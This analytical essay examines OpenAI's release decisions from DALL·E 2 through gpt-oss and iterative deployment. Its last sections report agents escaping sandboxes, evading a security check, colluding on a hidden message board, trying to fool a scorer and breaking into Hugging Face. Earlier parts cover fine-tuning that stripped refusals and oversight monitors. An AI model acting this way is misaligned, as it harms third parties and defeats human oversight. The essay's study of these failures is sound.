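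Stability AI, a much younger company, took weeks over a similar process. In August, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered researchers the weights of its own image generator and promised a public release soon. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put the number of researchers at just over a thousand and reported that the system was controversial because it lacked DALL·E 2's filters against images of public figures and toxic content. From August 22, anyone could download the weights. Willison (2022) wrote, "They released the whole thing," and noted that the system ran on a home computer with a good enough graphics card. Its license prohibited illegal uses and false information, but Stability AI could not cut off a user who ignored it.

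In 2019 several developers had held back out of respect for OpenAI's example. Stability AI did not, and its release alone was enough to give the public an unfiltered image generator. From then on, OpenAI's ban on pictures of public figures could stop DALL·E from producing fakes, but people could make them with Stability AI's model. A developer's caution can still limit its own contribution to the harm and teach it something about safeguards, as it seems to have done here. However, it protects the public much less when a close substitute is free.

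Competition may also have hurried OpenAI. When it dropped the waiting list, VentureBeat noted that Midjourney, another image generator, had opened to the public in July and Stable Diffusion in August. But OpenAI had begun inviting its million users a month before Stable Diffusion became public, and The Decoder had reported even earlier that a larger rollout was due that summer. The timing therefore fits both explanations, since OpenAI had already planned to widen access and by September also had a strong commercial reason not to wait.

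### Why GPT-4 waited more than six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In the meantime it launched ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. In GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4.

Outside experts known as red teamers tried to make GPT-4 do harmful things, and OpenAI used what they found to retrain it. OpenAI also collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. In the announcement that Willison quotes, it credited both the adversarial testing and the lessons from ChatGPT. The release of a weaker model was helping OpenAI prepare a stronger one that the public could not yet use.

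The work raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from about 30 percent, for an earlier version, to about 60 percent. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. The second comparison is weaker evidence of what the delay achieved, because the two models differed in more than the safety work done in those months.

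The outside testing had gaps. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examine whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. The group found it ineffective at this, but tested only earlier versions and could not fine-tune them. The final model was better in some of the relevant ways. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require further experiments.

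According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI spent the six-month delay fine-tuning GPT-4 for both safety and ease of use. OpenAI had learned from InstructGPT that these goals overlap, since a chatbot that makes fewer things up is both safer and easier to sell. So although the delay postponed revenue from GPT-4, some of the work would have made commercial sense anyway.

### The forecasts about racing

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it feared that releasing the model could set off a race in which safety standards fell, bad habits spread and advanced AI arrived sooner. It called this acceleration risk and gave it as one of its reasons for waiting six months before the release.

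To study the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction contests. It asked them how features of the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter publicity campaign than the one for GPT-3.

OpenAI did not wait another six months. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but the passage does not explain why that balance favored launching in March or how large an effect the forecasters expected. The size matters because a tiny reduction in racing might not have justified keeping a useful product from the public for half a year. The forecasters also judged only acceleration, so their answer does not settle whether a longer delay would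 have been better overall. OpenAI also called its method experimental.

Still, the forecasts matter for judging OpenAI's conduct. The company had identified a harm and asked people with a good forecasting record how to reduce it, and following their answer would have meant less time and attention in the market. A purely commercial motive doesn't easily explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-4 at all, or why it then published a forecast that made its own decision look worse. But if the delay was purely for safety, it is hard to see why OpenAI stopped at six months.

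OpenAI wrote that recent experience had shown the limits of quiet launches, especially when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. A separate analysis in the card found that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. Cottier's account of GPT-3 suggests why both points are plausible. Well-equipped rivals mostly need to learn that something works and that people want it, and they can learn this from the public's response even if the developer doesn't promote the model.

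With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld much more of the technical knowledge. It had published GPT-3's design and training settings, but its GPT-4 report left out such details, including how it had built the training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as quoted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune that as models became capable of serious harm, limiting information about how companies made them would be important for safety. Given what had helped DeepMind and Google, withholding these details was a more sensible way to slow rivals than keeping the weights private. It also protected OpenAI's lead, as OpenAI acknowledged.

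### Open weights again in 2025

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published language model weights for the first time since GPT-2. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two models as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their license allows people to use and change them freely.

Competition had helped persuade OpenAI to change its approach. In January, after the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about releasing its models (Fortune, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). In April, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, pointed to customers who wanted to run models on their own machines, adapt them or keep full control of their data (Willison, 2025). OpenAI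 also presented the release as a way to build the world's AI infrastructure on democratic foundations.

The reasons OpenAI gave in 2020 for offering an API were now weaker. The smaller model could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, so its size no longer prevented ordinary users from running it. Publishing these models also put less revenue at risk, because OpenAI kept the technology behind its most advanced models secret, including the forthcoming GPT-5. The remaining objection was that OpenAI could not take the weights back after releasing them. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reported that Altman still wanted more safety tests in July.

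For those tests, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers played the part of a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats and at breaking into computer systems.

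The training helped considerably in biology but very little in cybersecurity. On most of the tests, the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level of danger. In biology, it did somewhat better than other companies' best open models on some tests and about as well on others. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add only a little to what attackers could already get, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

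This was an improvement on 2019, when OpenAI had mostly watched for signs of harm. With gpt-oss, it tried to produce the dangerous version itself before anyone else could. The comparison with other open models was also fairly cautious, because the researchers gave only their own model the extra training and so probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others. But they had limited training data, used simple tools, and mostly tested the model on harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so a determined attacker might get further.

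A bigger problem is that if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each can truthfully call its added risk small while the total risk keeps growing. If ten successive releases are each 3 percent more capable than the last, the final model is 34 percent more capable than the one that preceded the series. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger and said that developers must also consider the absolute level of risk.

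That requires a clear limit, and outsiders could not see the one OpenAI used. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent, all except a request for clear criteria for rating a model's danger as "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

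METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve what it published. METR said this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's request. OpenAI had also asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

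## OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI gave its general reasons for releasing models in two statements, *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 and *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025, five months before it published the gpt-oss weights. Both are about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined in 2023 as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not number its premises, but its reasoning comes to this:

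1. Progress is continuous. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. A developer can therefore learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one.
3. Theory and laboratory work cannot supply all the lessons. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, and real use exposes problems that nobody foresaw.
4. Society needs time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write laws, and people adapt better once they have used the technology themselves.
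5. Mistakes cost less while AI systems are still fairly weak.
6. So releasing each system early makes later ones safer.

To justify iterative deployment, OpenAI has to show that private study misses too much, as well as that progress is continuous. A company that expects smooth progress could study each model privately for a year and still learn a good deal about the next one. The poor record of expert predictions is some evidence that private study misses too much. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is better evidence, because customers misused that model in ways the company had not expected.

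Even if progress is continuous and every step is the same size, the steps could come too fast for a company to learn from one before taking the next. In 2023, OpenAI thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that the last stages would probably be fast even if the transition began slowly.

In 2025, OpenAI also qualified its claim that lessons carry over, calling insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It was then developing reasoning models, which it considered a new paradigm, and wanted to learn about them from real use. If older models are a poor guide to a new kind of model, a developer can learn more by releasing one, but the effects are also harder to predict.

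### When OpenAI would change course

OpenAI never promised to release everything. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift as deployment empowered malicious actors, disrupted society and the economy, or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans. It expected to become more cautious than many users would like, and said it would operate as if the risks were existential.

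OpenAI also supported independent audits before the release of new systems. It thought that developers might at some point need outside review before training a model, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It wanted public standards for when to stop training a model, when to consider it safe to release and when to withdraw it from use.

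In 2025, OpenAI added that the risks of some future model might be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it would look for ways to reduce those risks, probably while testing the model in secure settings. For hard choices, it referred to its Preparedness Framework, a policy on evaluating models before deployment.

Neither statement contains a threshold, so an outsider could not use them to tell whether it was time to change course. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 despite forecasts that waiting longer would reduce the danger of accelerating a race.

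The 2025 statement is also somewhat in tension with itself. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, but a company that acts before anyone is harmed cannot use harm in actual use to decide when to act. It has to rely on laboratory tests or theory, which OpenAI considered insufficient on their own.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that a company expecting a sudden leap in AI capability can only practice for that moment, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example.

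Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected on X within days. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He denied that any part of the decision rested on a view of AGI as discontinuous. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

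Brundage also asked what evidence showed that the caution was disproportionate given the information available in 2019. He thought in hindsight that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but he did not think this made it a responsible choice at the time.

Brundage's larger worry was about future models. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the statement but thought the passage on GPT-2 set up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

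OpenAI seems to have softened the passage at about this time. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the statement, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI called its caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The current text has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". By adding "initially", OpenAI acknowledged that it eventually published the model, but it still did not mention that it had done so in stages.

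The events of 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of how the release worked. OpenAI used each size of GPT-2 to judge how risky the next might be, which makes sense only if researchers can learn something about a larger system from a smaller one. But he overstated the release's similarity to iterative deployment, because OpenAI did not announce any stages at first and it published GPT-2's weights instead of keeping control of the model.

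OpenAI's account of its motives also has some support, since the decision was partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models. But the employees who described this motive to Shevlane expected progress to speed up, which does not imply a sudden leap. A company can also rehearse for a danger that it expects to approach gradually.

Brundage has the better argument about hindsight. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at one in ten, even a justified delay would have looked unnecessary afterward nine times out of ten. One harmless model is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right, but a company that raised a long series of false alarms should eventually lower its estimates.

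Other critics questioned iterative deployment itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that it works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be so alike. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behavior before the developer has fully dealt with it. The method carries this risk even when it works, because someone has to run into a problem before the company can learn from it.

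### What if the next model is very different?

Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, given proper precautions, but disagreed with OpenAI about how long it would keep working. He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and OpenAI's Deep Research tool could each plausibly count as a jump in capability, and he expected the most important jumps to come later. He thought safety methods might stop working just as models became able to do far more damage, because greater capability would help cause both.

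Whether past progress was smooth depends partly on what one measures. A general trend can continue steadily while a particular skill, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, seems to appear suddenly. Particular skills probably matter more for iterative deployment, because safeguards have to work against any new ability a model has.

Mowshowitz concluded that iterative deployment is a good policy only if a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". Otherwise each uneventful release becomes a reason for the next. He argued that if AI's abilities grow exponentially, a company that responds only to effects it can already see will respond too late. One of OpenAI's stated principles is to "embrace" uncertainty, and he found it strange to do that by deploying a system that might not be safe.

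He would allow much bolder releases when a company keeps control of the model, because the company then has better options if something goes wrong. He thinks the point of releasing a model step by step is to learn its effects while its maker can still turn it off. GPT-2 fits this imperfectly, since OpenAI could withhold the next size but could not turn off the ones it had already published.

Mowshowitz also disagreed with OpenAI about the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI called it a Rorschach test because people who expected a leap saw a setback for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz thought this missed the launch's main effects, which were to set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. None of these depends much on whether progress is continuous. He added that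 a release can help rivals copy a model and get other companies into the habit of releasing their own models as soon as they are ready.

Mowshowitz saw iterative deployment as mainly a business decision, and called its current agreement with safety "essentially a coincidence". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also said that OpenAI's new view suited its commercial strategy. If so, OpenAI would have little commercial reason to notice when the safety argument for iterative deployment stopped applying.

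### When is a limited release worth the risk?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, and that releasing it to everyone has a value of 10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Immediate full release then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the company should not do it, even though the system is probably safe. A company that required overwhelming evidence of danger before withholding a system would release this one.

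Now suppose the company first releases the system to 5 percent of users. If the system is dangerous, this trial has an 80 percent chance of revealing it, in which case the company withdraws the system. The trial has one-twentieth of the benefits and harms of a full release, so it is worth −0.55. The chance that the system is dangerous and the trial fails to reveal it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Full release after an uneventful trial therefore adds 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5, for a total of 4.45.

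This example illustrates the case for iterative deployment. The trial itself loses a little on average, but if nothing goes wrong, the chance of danger falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. That is low enough to justify full release, which is worthwhile when the chance is below about 5 percent.

The company could instead test the system privately before releasing it. If testing catches a share *r* of dangers, this option is worth 9 − 20(1 − *r*), which beats the limited release if *r* exceeds about 77 percent. If the delay reduces this value by 1, testing must catch about 82 percent. OpenAI would add that the company would also learn lessons for later systems from a limited release. If those lessons are worth 2 and private testing provides none, testing must catch about 87 percent, even without any loss from delay.

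The company can also test the model before a limited release. A test that catches only half of all dangers is worth −1 by itself, but it is very useful in this combination.

| What the company does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never releases the system | 0 |
| Releases it to everyone at once | −11 |
| Releases it to 5 percent of users, then to everyone | 4.45 |
| Runs a test that catches 80 percent of dangers, then releases it to everyone | 5 |
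| Runs a test that catches 50 percent, then releases it to 5 percent, then to everyone | 6.95 |

The last figure assumes that the trial reveals 80 percent of what the test missed. If the trial would also have revealed everything the test caught, the combination is worth 4.95, which is still better than the trial alone.

The result changes if even the small release can do the full harm. The trial then loses 0.1 × 200 = 20 and gains only 0.45, so it is worth −19.55. Adding the 5 from the later release gives a total of −14.55. This assumes that an undetected danger does its damage again at full release. If it does damage only once, the total is −10.55. Learning from a small release makes sense only when the harm is roughly proportional to the size of the release or the company can stop it in time.

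The trial must also reveal at least about 58 percent of dangers. Otherwise, the company does better by never releasing the system, unless it can test the system first.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Economists have studied this choice in more general models. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might prove disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. People learn about the risk only by waiting, growing more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. They learn equally fast however many sectors have switched.

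Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and accelerating once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. One illustration assumes a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. By the model's formula, the estimated probability of a disaster would still be about 8 percent after 20 years without one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

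If the possible damage is large, a better technology calls for slower adoption, because faster improvement also makes a disaster worse and a short delay loses little of the large long-run benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. This applies to any company that decides for itself when deployment has become too risky.

But Acemoglu and Lensman assumed away the benefit OpenAI claims. They defended this by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledged that early adoption might help people learn.

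Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption. In his model of two periods, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible adoption that takes place in the first period. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *d* the larger damage if AI is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is harmful, and *δ* the weight on the second period. If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once whenever *μ* is at most (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the payoff gives a plus.)

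If *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, a society with no chance to learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 20 percent. If it can learn by doing, it should adopt at up to about 32 percent, accepting an expected loss now in exchange for knowledge.

Gans compared this with what he called lab learning, in which researchers can discover harms without any adoption. He asked how each kind of learning should change first-period adoption, compared with when no learning is possible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt even without learning.

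| | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| **Lab learning** | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

With the same numbers and irreversible adoption, an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 15 percent should limit adoption to about 73 percent in the first period. A mild pessimist who puts it at 21 percent should set adoption at about 47 percent rather than zero.

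Gans gives OpenAI's case its best formal support, but two assumptions limit that support. First, he was mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, while OpenAI said it plans for existential risks. Second, the case for a small release depends on a few users exposing most of the problems. If learning is instead proportional to adoption, a 5 percent trial would reveal only 5 percent of dangers. In the invented example, an uneventful trial would then leave the chance of danger at nearly 10 percent, too high for a full release.

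*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The company chooses how far to scale up but cannot scale back. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. A regulator knows no more than the company and must set a policy without knowing exactly how the company learns or what it wants.

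An adaptive speed limit has the best worst-case result of any policy. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, but the company may go slower. If a company that likes to gamble chooses to wait, waiting is good for everyone else too. When the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with that worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace.

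An adaptive speed limit resembles iterative deployment, except that someone other than the developer sets the maximum pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit and how to enforce it. They also say that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. Brundage's distinction applies here too, since we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the letter was reasonable in 2023.

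In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a company could learn if it paused development and spent the time on safety research. The scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Going from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for slowing AI development.

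The alternative is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for a year and then follow the original development path 12 months late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can follow that path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service.

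This plan relies on the same claim as OpenAI's argument, that lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones. If half of what the company learns becomes useless as models advance, the plan can keep monthly risk below Gan's limit only if safety research is more productive than it is under the central assumption. So this claim doesn't by itself favor deployment over delay, because the benefits of early deployment and of a year spent studying today's models both depend on how much carries over.

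In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is a reason to keep developing before pausing. Li Gan tested a similar idea with a 12-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to begin the pause moves from the start to about month nine. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause starts immediately. If only one of those changes occurs, waiting barely lowers the risk.

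Gan also assumes that half of a company's normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and could come, for example, from studying deployed models. A company that gives all its computing power to customers during a pause would therefore still learn about safety, but less than a quarter as fast as if it moved its research computing power into safety. Nobody has measured these rates, so the comparison is only illustrative.

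The scenario also shows that continuous progress can leave very little time to learn. Capability rises smoothly, but the company covers the upper half of the range, where three-quarters of the danger lies, in the last three months. It could hardly release a model, study the results and correct the next one in that time.

### Misuse, misalignment and society's response

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of failure: people misusing AI, AI acting against human intentions or values (misalignment), and AI disrupting society. Deployment reveals more about some of these failures than others, and some cause harm that is harder to undo.

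Deployment is a good way to find common, visible misuse, such as the medical spam that OpenAI discovered among GPT-3's customers, but a bad way to find rare misuse by experts. A trial will find nothing if nobody tries to build a biological weapon with the model, and withdrawing the model will not help if somebody has already succeeded. Even a small release can do the full harm, because one user with access may be enough. Private tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss are a better source of evidence about this kind of misuse.

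Misalignment is harder to find in advance because real work is longer and more varied than tests. In 2026, OpenAI discovered some failures in its long-running agents only by using them. A company can get some of this experience by having its own staff use a model before it gives outsiders access, but staff will not use the model in every way that customers do.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection against misalignment, including safety training, testing and monitoring, so that a serious failure requires all of them to fail. Mowshowitz doubts that these layers are independent. If a very capable model's safety training has failed, the skills that let it get past one of the remaining layers would mostly get it past the others. An uneventful trial would then be weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model. In the invented example, the limited release is worth 4.45 if the trial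 reveals 80 percent of dangers but −1.55 if it reveals only half.

The case for deployment is strongest when the goal is to learn how society responds to AI, because laboratories cannot reproduce that response. Gans points out that a laboratory can find the direct effects of AI but not what happens after people adjust to it. In schools, for instance, AI may make students harder to assess and less motivated, but in the longer run it could also give them new and more personal ways to learn.

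But this kind of learning is slow and may come too late to reverse the change. Acemoglu and Lensman also give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models once they are part of secondary education, even if they clearly harm learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, so releasing a model more widely would not necessarily reveal them sooner.

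OpenAI itself assumed that people and institutions need time to adapt to AI. An early release lets them start adapting, but they get that time only if the next large step does not follow too soon. If Mowshowitz is right about the money and attention ChatGPT attracted, its release gave the public early experience of AI but also shortened the time they had to adjust to it.

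## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026: failures found in use

Until 2026, most of what OpenAI learned from deployment was about how people used its models. That year, it also began to find cases of models doing harmful or forbidden things that nobody had asked for. The first came from a general-purpose model that can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and that had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored the model's behavior.

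### A model withdrawn from staff

On July 20, OpenAI reported that its new model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. Earlier models had usually given up. In one case, the new model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published its result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, it evaded the check and told the user it was doing so.

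OpenAI's existing tests, which suited models that work for shorter periods, had missed this behavior. Many safety controls also checked actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained the model further. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. OpenAI then put the model back into a small number of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and by July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks and OpenAI had noticed no serious circumvention.

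The replay is the weakest part of this evidence. OpenAI did not say how many cases it replayed, what share the safeguards caught or what result would have kept the model offline. If there were 30 cases and the safeguards missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be almost 10 percent. OpenAI already knew about these situations, so replaying them could reveal little about new kinds of failure. Some of the "low-severity" misses were not obviously minor. In one, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

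### What the pause supports

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment" because no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior. The episode supports that reason, since OpenAI had tested the model and ordinary work still revealed something important that the tests had missed.

But in 2023 and 2025 OpenAI defended releasing systems to the world, and it learned all of this while no one outside the company had the model. The episode is therefore at least as good an argument for withholding it. If OpenAI had relied on its existing tests and released the model, it might have discovered the same failures on its customers' computers.

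Internal use has some advantages over public release as a way to learn about a model, because a company can watch its staff's sessions closely and suspend access without taking a paid service away from anyone. But employees have little reason to misuse the model, and their use of it doesn't show how society will respond. Internal use therefore helps a company find misalignment but reveals little about misuse or social disruption, which is a reason to put it before a public release. OpenAI similarly describes its own approach as fixing problems before expanding access. On that reading, iterative deployment includes a period of withholding, and OpenAI's present practice is closer to its handling of GPT-2 than its 2025 statement suggests.

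Even this small deployment had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse by pausing the model, although nobody was hurt. OpenAI quickly took down the contest entry, but other participants had already seen its training method, and several later record-setting entries built on it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day this report came out, OpenAI's investigators linked the company's own models to a break-in at Hugging Face, a major online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the next day.

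The attack came from a test, not from a public or internal deployment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software, to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

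OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had set up and used a message board anyway. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

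Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

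Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. One recognized that it had no permission and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to go.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and entered a few accounts on other services. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

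Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Restrictions on public models had hindered a defender, while a model that OpenAI had not released at all carried out most of the attack. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its program for trusted security users.

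### Were the July lessons in place?

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents going online without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Security staff begin repairing a service that the agents have overloaded, while the leaders responsible do not know about the message board |
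| July 8 | With tests running again, the agents set up a new board |
| July 11–13 | The agents carry out the main attack on Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its models |

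Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. Yet the monitor for whole runs probably already existed, since OpenAI had restored access to its long-running model several weeks before July 20.

OpenAI had left those safeguards off during ExploitGym to measure the most its models could do. It also did not use its software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployment and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest activities.

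Wanting to measure maximum capability is reasonable, and OpenAI had done something similar before publishing the gpt-oss weights. But this only justifies removing safeguards that would stop a model from attempting its task. A monitor that silently alerts staff would not have affected the measurement. OpenAI later ran a related test with its safeguards in observation-only mode, so such monitoring was evidently possible.

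OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely during ExploitGym. Both findings suggest that the public product was better protected than the private test, but both come from OpenAI alone. METR's agreement with the company did not cover how well safeguards worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stood by its findings, but its counts are approximate because it relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material.

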